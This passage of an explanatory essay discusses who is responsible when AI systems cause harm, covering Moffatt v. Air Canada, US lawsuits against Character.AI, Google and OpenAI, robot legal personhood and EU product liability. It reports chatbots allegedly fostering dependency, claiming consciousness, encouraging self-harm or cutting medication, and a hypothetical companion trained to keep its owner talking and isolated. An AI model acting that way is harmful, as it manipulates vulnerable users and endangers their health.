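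These cases suggest that whether makers have an excuse depends on what they knew, what they could have found out and what they could have done. Whether the machine is a moral agent may bear on those questions. If the companion could really reconsider its values, for example, its makers might find it harder to predict. But it would be the unpredictability that helped to excuse them, and it would do so equally if the machine were not an agent. They would also have to explain why they sold something so unpredictable to lonely people.

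In practice, the larger problem is often finding out who did what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the company had tested it inadequately, and staff did not properly follow up reports of accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had got used to ignoring them. The investigators found it hard to blame any single person even though many of those involved could have acted differently, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

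### Corporations and AI systems

Christian List compares AI systems with corporations, which also pursue goals and affect people's lives without being human individuals. Both can cause harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, a person or company has agreed to accept liability, or both.

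People who hold a corporation responsible don't usually excuse its managers. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished and was not satisfied with fines for the banks. So even if List is right that an AI system could be a responsible agent, its makers could be responsible too, as directors are alongside their company.

A corporation can also bear responsibility that its members do not. Suppose each director acted reasonably on what she knew, but the company had no procedure for combining their information. It would then make sense to blame the company for a failure that no director could have prevented alone. A machine could bear responsibility in this way only if it met List's conditions for moral agency.

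Unlike an ordinary robot, a company also has money. A court can order the hotel to pay the man, but an order against the robot receptionist would get him nothing unless someone had put funds in its name. List's second option, in which someone accepts the liability, is therefore more useful to victims than his first.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and then applied. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

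British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

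The tribunal did not need to decide whether a chatbot could be a moral agent, because Air Canada's argument would have been poor even if its chatbot had been a person. If a human employee had given the same wrong answer at a ticket desk, a court would normally still have held the airline liable, even though the employee was clearly an agent.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, draws from this the general rule that courts should treat chatbots as if they were agents of the companies that provide them, even though chatbots are not people. He argues that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. He thinks disclaimers should not be a complete defence, and compares them to a car company's announcement that its brakes sometimes fail and drivers should not rely on them.

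His rule would work well for chatbots that act as doctors or lawyers, but it would do little for the woman. A human friend who told her she looked tired and offered to read with her would not be liable for anything. The companion's advice is objectionable because its manufacturer trained it to keep her and all its other customers talking. A rule based only on the conversation does not address that training.

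### Companion chatbots in court

Lawyers in the United States have instead mostly sued over chatbots' design. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had made him emotionally dependent on it and that the service lacked safeguards for vulnerable users.

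In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed much of the case to proceed. According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, she allowed the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability but rejected a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

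Kentucky sued Character.AI in the same month. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports that the attorney general released an uncensored version of the complaint on 7 October. The complaint alleges that the company designed its products to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing, and that the products encourage isolation and self-injury. The circumstances of the conversations cited in the complaint are unclear. Character.AI has said that it prioritises users' safety, and Google has said that it played no part in developing the products.

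In a lawsuit reported in March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini persuaded his son that it was conscious and in love with him, and eventually encouraged him to kill himself. According to the complaint, Gavalas once asked whether they were role-playing, and Gemini replied that they were not. Although the chatbot allegedly claimed to be conscious, the suit seeks to hold Google responsible for designing it to talk that way, with claims including defective design, negligence and failure to warn.

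OpenAI faces similar claims over ChatGPT. *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (Sen, 2026) describes a suit that Bowen Wan's parents filed on 27 October 2026. They allege that before their daughter died, ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. In July, a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking medical help before he suffered a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a substitute for professional care. It has also denied responsibility in an earlier case, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought in 2025 after his suicide.

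None of the companies' replies in these reports blames the chatbot. They refer to newer versions, to what users should rely on and to who built the product. The legal dispute is largely about whether a chatbot is a product or a service that provides information. Someone harmed by a defective product can often win without proving the company was careless, while someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. Neither side needs to show whether the chatbot is a responsible agent.

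Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

### Robots as legal persons

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, for example by owning property or appearing in court as a defendant. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission did not take it up, and in October 2020 Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

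Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to such things as animals or bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and keep responsibility for harm with people and companies.

None of these measures could settle whether a robot is a moral agent. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but nobody blames the river when it floods. A newborn baby is a legal person too. American slave states denied most of the rights of legal persons to enslaved people, who were as much moral agents as anyone else. Legislators grant legal personhood for practical reasons, such as letting a company sign contracts or giving a river a representative in court. They could grant or refuse a robot this status regardless of how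 much it understood.

If a robot with its own legal personality and a €50,000 insurance fund causes €200,000 of damage, a victim who can sue only the robot loses €150,000. If she can also sue its manufacturer, she can recover the full amount. Bryson's fear that companies would use robots to shed their liabilities is therefore reasonable for laws that make the robot liable instead of its makers, but a law could make both liable.

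The European Union keeps liability with companies. Its new product liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts must take into account what a product may learn after its sale, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. This removes much of the gap Matthias described, at least for compensation. But a manufacturer can generally still escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

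### Who must explain, pay and change the machine

At the hotel, the operator owes the man an explanation because it chose to keep the last room for members and have the robot say there were none. The programmer owes him one too, since she could have written "we have no rooms for non-members tonight". The robot could report its rule if someone had built it to, but could not explain why loyal customers should matter more than a man with nowhere to sleep.

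If anyone has to pay the man, it is the hotel. The European product rules wouldn't help him, because they cover injury and damage to property or data, and he suffered neither. Other laws might, such as the long-standing English rule that innkeepers must take in travellers when they have room. The hotel must also have the machine's programmer delete or rewrite the line.

The companion's manufacturer has more to explain: why it rewarded long conversations, what its records contain about cancelled visits, and when its staff first noticed them. The woman can also ask the companion, but its account of its own motives would be unreliable. If another firm trained the underlying model, she may need answers from both, and the firm that sold her the companion should at least find out who chose the reward.

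Probably no one has to pay her for a single missed visit. If months of isolation led to diagnosed depression, she might have a claim under the European rules, which cover medically recognised harm to mental health. She would still have to answer the objection that she decided to stay at home. An American court might ask whether rewarding long conversations was a defect in the design. The manufacturer could owe her a refund and an apology even if no court would order them.

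Only the manufacturer, or whichever firm trained the model, can remove the companion's tendency to keep owners talking. The woman can tell the companion to encourage her visits, but she can't change the reward it was trained on. If the companion turned out to be a responsible agent and promised to do better, she could hold it to that promise, but the manufacturer would still have to change how it trains companions.
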